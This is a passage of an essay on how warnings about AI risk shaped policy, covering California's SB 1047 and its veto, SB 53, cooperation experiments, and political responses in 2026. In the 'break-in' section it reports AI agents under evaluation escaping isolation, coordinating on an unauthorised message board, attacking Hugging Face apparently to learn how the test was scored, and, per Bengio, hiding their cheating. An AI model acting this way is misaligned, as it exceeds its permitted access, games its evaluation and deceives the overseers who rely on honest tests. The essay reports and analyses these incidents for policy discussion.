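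Enforcement can also bring about cooperation, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend it, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In the game, suppose the group decides that everyone must contribute all 20 chips. A player who holds back her ten expensive chips gains €8 after allowing for the lost returns and the extra risk. A fine of slightly more than €8 would remove the temptation, even if the players still disagreed about the threshold.

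The game differs from AI development in two ways that make cooperation on AI harder than the game suggests. The game adds up everyone's efforts, so nine careful players can sometimes make up for a careless one, but a single company might build an uncontrollable system however careful the others are. Players also gained only a few euros by holding back, while whoever leads in AI expects enormous profits. Cooperation on AI is easier in one respect, because only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, and governments can monitor that many.

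### The California bill

Soares's main example of timid communication is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that friends of his had worked on. He says it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. The version that legislators passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required much more.

The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests. From January 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers could not punish employees who reported dangers. They had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue them.

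The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on the same scale from an AI that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime.

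In August 2024, Bengio and Hinton joined the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell in supporting the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they write that the exact nature and timing of the risks "remain uncertain", but that they can say confidently that the risks are "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. They never mention extinction, and they stress that the bill asks little of developers, who would need no licence or permission and would assess their own risks. That month Bengio (2024), replying to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill, also called it a "light touch" first step.

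Soares finds this kind of argument fishy, and here he has a point. A legislator could fairly ask why people who fear a catastrophe are so pleased that a law contains no licensing. The professors answer that the law was the bare minimum and a first step. That answer is politically reasonable, but it makes the danger sound smaller.

The opponents' main complaint was about evidence. NetChoice (2024), a trade association writing with other groups, argued that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She added that the standard tests developers would need did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats).

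Lofgren's letter counts against part of Soares's explanation. He argues that politicians didn't see the bill as about extinction and took it for an attempt by big companies to use regulation against smaller rivals. Lofgren understood that the bill's supporters were worried about existential risk, even though the bill's list of harms doesn't mention extinction. She rejected the bill because she thought they had too little evidence.

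Both houses passed the bill, so the hedged case persuaded a majority of California's legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agrees that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but insists that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objects that the bill covers only the largest models, though smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it applies whether or not anyone uses a model for something risky.

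In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough. Newsom's two demands are compatible only if tests, trends in capability or minor accidents provide good evidence before a catastrophe does. Newsom doesn't explain in his message how much evidence would be enough, so a company could always ask for more.

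Someone who helped write the bill told Soares that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been watered down a little more. Soares thinks it failed because its supporters weren't frank, but he admits that the episode fits both explanations. The veto message gives neither much support. Newsom asked for evidence, and a letter putting the risk at 95% would have contained the same evidence as the one he received. A frank demand for stronger rules might have made the bill look more consistent, but it would also have given him more to object to.

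The professors predicted that rejecting the bill's basic measures would look like an even clearer mistake "within a year", when more capable models came out. The safeguards that companies added in 2025 against biological weapons fit that forecast fairly well, but the incidents that would have been the best reply to Lofgren came almost two years after the letter.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It drops the vetoed bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Companies that break the law face fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

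Bengio's careful wording seems to have reached the legislators who worked on SB 53, California's new AI law. In 2025, an analysis for the California State Assembly quoted the passage on the evidence dilemma from the first full International AI Safety Report. The passage supports caution about both acting too early and waiting too long, and so does the law. Hedging helped produce SB 53, but it is a weak law that mainly makes companies produce information, which is what someone who accepted the passage would choose.

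### A break-in and a resignation

The evidence Newsom wanted arrived in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

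SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the Attorney General. The ban on using dangerous models would not have applied, because the bill exempted reasonable evaluations. The damage also fell far short of the bill's definition of a critical harm.

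In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested how much such a warning might help governments cooperate, using a game with 240 people in Western Australia. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds to avoid a disaster. Most groups at first knew only that the threshold, the total needed to avoid it, lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

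The vaguer warning hardly helped. By the end, 40% of the groups that received it had contributed at least $120, the average threshold, compared with 30% of groups that received no warning. The figure was 70% for groups that received the precise warning and 90% for groups that knew the threshold from the start. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, but groups with the precise warning contributed significantly more in the second half than groups with no warning.

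The break-in resembles the vaguer warning. It showed that current agents can escape a badly sealed test and coordinate, which makes the dangerous level of capability look nearer. But people regained control, so that level is still ahead, and nobody can say whether it is one generation of models away or ten. If the games are a guide, an incident like this will lead to a lot of alarm and many pledges, but people will do less than they pledge.

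The alarm took a while to spread. In July and August, most people in the Engagious focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in, but Coxon's post in September reached far more of them. The post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's farewell to OpenAI in 2024, which made much the same complaint, had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about a million in two days.

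Sharma was at least as blunt as Coxon and left the same company only seven months earlier, so bluntness can't explain a hundredfold difference. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had meanwhile turned against the data centres that run AI. Polls moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about electricity prices. Hinton had no such resentment to draw on in 2023, when most people were still amazed by ChatGPT.

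Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, a concept developed by the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it so that others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence about the danger. The newsletter Interconnects more cynically attributes the response to the fact that fear sells. Fear probably did contribute, but frightening warnings were also available in February, so fear alone doesn't explain the response.

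Politicians responded within about two days. Soares had quoted Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, as an example of someone who saw AI safety rules mainly as a gift to China. Cruz now called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Neither Hinton's departure from Google nor Leike's from OpenAI had produced a similar response. Cruz's change of tone is some evidence against a simple version of Soares's theory, since he was responding to the word "could" and a figure of more than 10%. It fits the more careful version, in which people should say plainly whatever they believe.

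### How the pioneers' language changed

Two weeks after Coxon's post, Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had recently taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" and had changed their answers to hide their cheating. He called the dangers "real and imminent", then said in the next sentence that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

Two years earlier, in 2024, he and the other professors had written that some catastrophic risks *could* emerge within years. His language was now more forceful, mostly because he could describe misbehaviour that had already happened. He was about as uncertain as before about where it would lead, and he gave the Council no probability and didn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

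His language had hardened more than his demands. In 2026 he asked that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, which is close to what he had told US senators in December 2023. SB 1047 had been a weaker compromise that might pass. He also asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance.

Bengio proposes insurance even though he says that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. An insurer who can't tell whether a billion-dollar accident has a 1% or a 10% chance of happening this year would charge an AI company closer to $100 million than $10 million. The company would then be paying for the uncertainty, so it would have a reason to reduce it. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that destroyed the economy or killed the policyholders. Insurance would make companies more careful about accidents that people survive, and Bengio needs the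 licences to guard against the rest.

Bengio went further in October, in an open letter to researchers at the leading companies (Bengio, 2026). Its headline is a call for those who prioritise safety to leave. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. Summarising what he, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each told the Security Council, he writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

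Taken literally, that sentence is too strong. Nobody can reduce the risk to zero, as Bengio himself said in 2023, and his laboratory's guardrail would allow actions whose estimated risk is below a limit. The sentence makes more sense as a protest against companies that accept a risk on everybody's behalf. It is also about the least hedged statement he has made, although he doesn't say how likely the catastrophe is.

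His advice to leave has drawbacks that he only partly addresses in the letter. He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but people also believe insiders. Hubinger's figure made headlines because he leads safety research at Anthropic and had stayed there. If everyone who worries resigns, the companies will be left with the people who worry least, and the next warning will come from someone who no longer sees the unreleased models. Bengio also has an interest here, since LawZero is hiring. However, some of those who stay may not be warning anybody. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues had come to accept the race and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

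Hinton did not raise his percentages in 2026, but after briefing senators in September he said Congress had perhaps a year to act. A deadline is harder to ignore than a percentage because it gives officials a time after which action would be too late.

### What governments had done by December

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. In December, Reuters reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have made outside audits compulsory in California from the start of the year. The companies are therefore accepting one of the bill's measures a year later, without legal force.

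The threshold games give some reason to doubt such promises. When the players didn't know where the threshold was, 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged. Companies may be more likely to keep their promises, because they have reputations to protect and the anonymous students in the games didn't. Hiring an auditor is also easy to verify, so it will soon be clear which companies have done it.

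In early December, Transformer described three major bills proposed by members of Congress, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In 2024, Bengio and Hinton had assured California's leaders that the state's bill did not require this kind of permission. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

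In the United States, the five months after the break-in brought more federal proposals of this strength than three years of warnings had. This suggests that incidents moved politicians more than either way of framing the danger did. But the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in caused the proposals. Over the same months, models became much more capable and voters turned against data centres, and Coxon's post came between the break-in and most of the political response.

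The warnings also affected how people understood the incidents. Someone who had never heard of misalignment could have taken the break-in for an ordinary security failure, as LeCun largely did. Hinton and Bengio had spent three years describing systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and legislators already had drafts covering incident reports, audits and shutdowns. Those drafts might have gone no further without the break-in, but they saved Congress from having to start from nothing in September.

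The SAFE AI Act may still be too slow for Hinton, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, about ten months after the one-year deadline he gave the senators.
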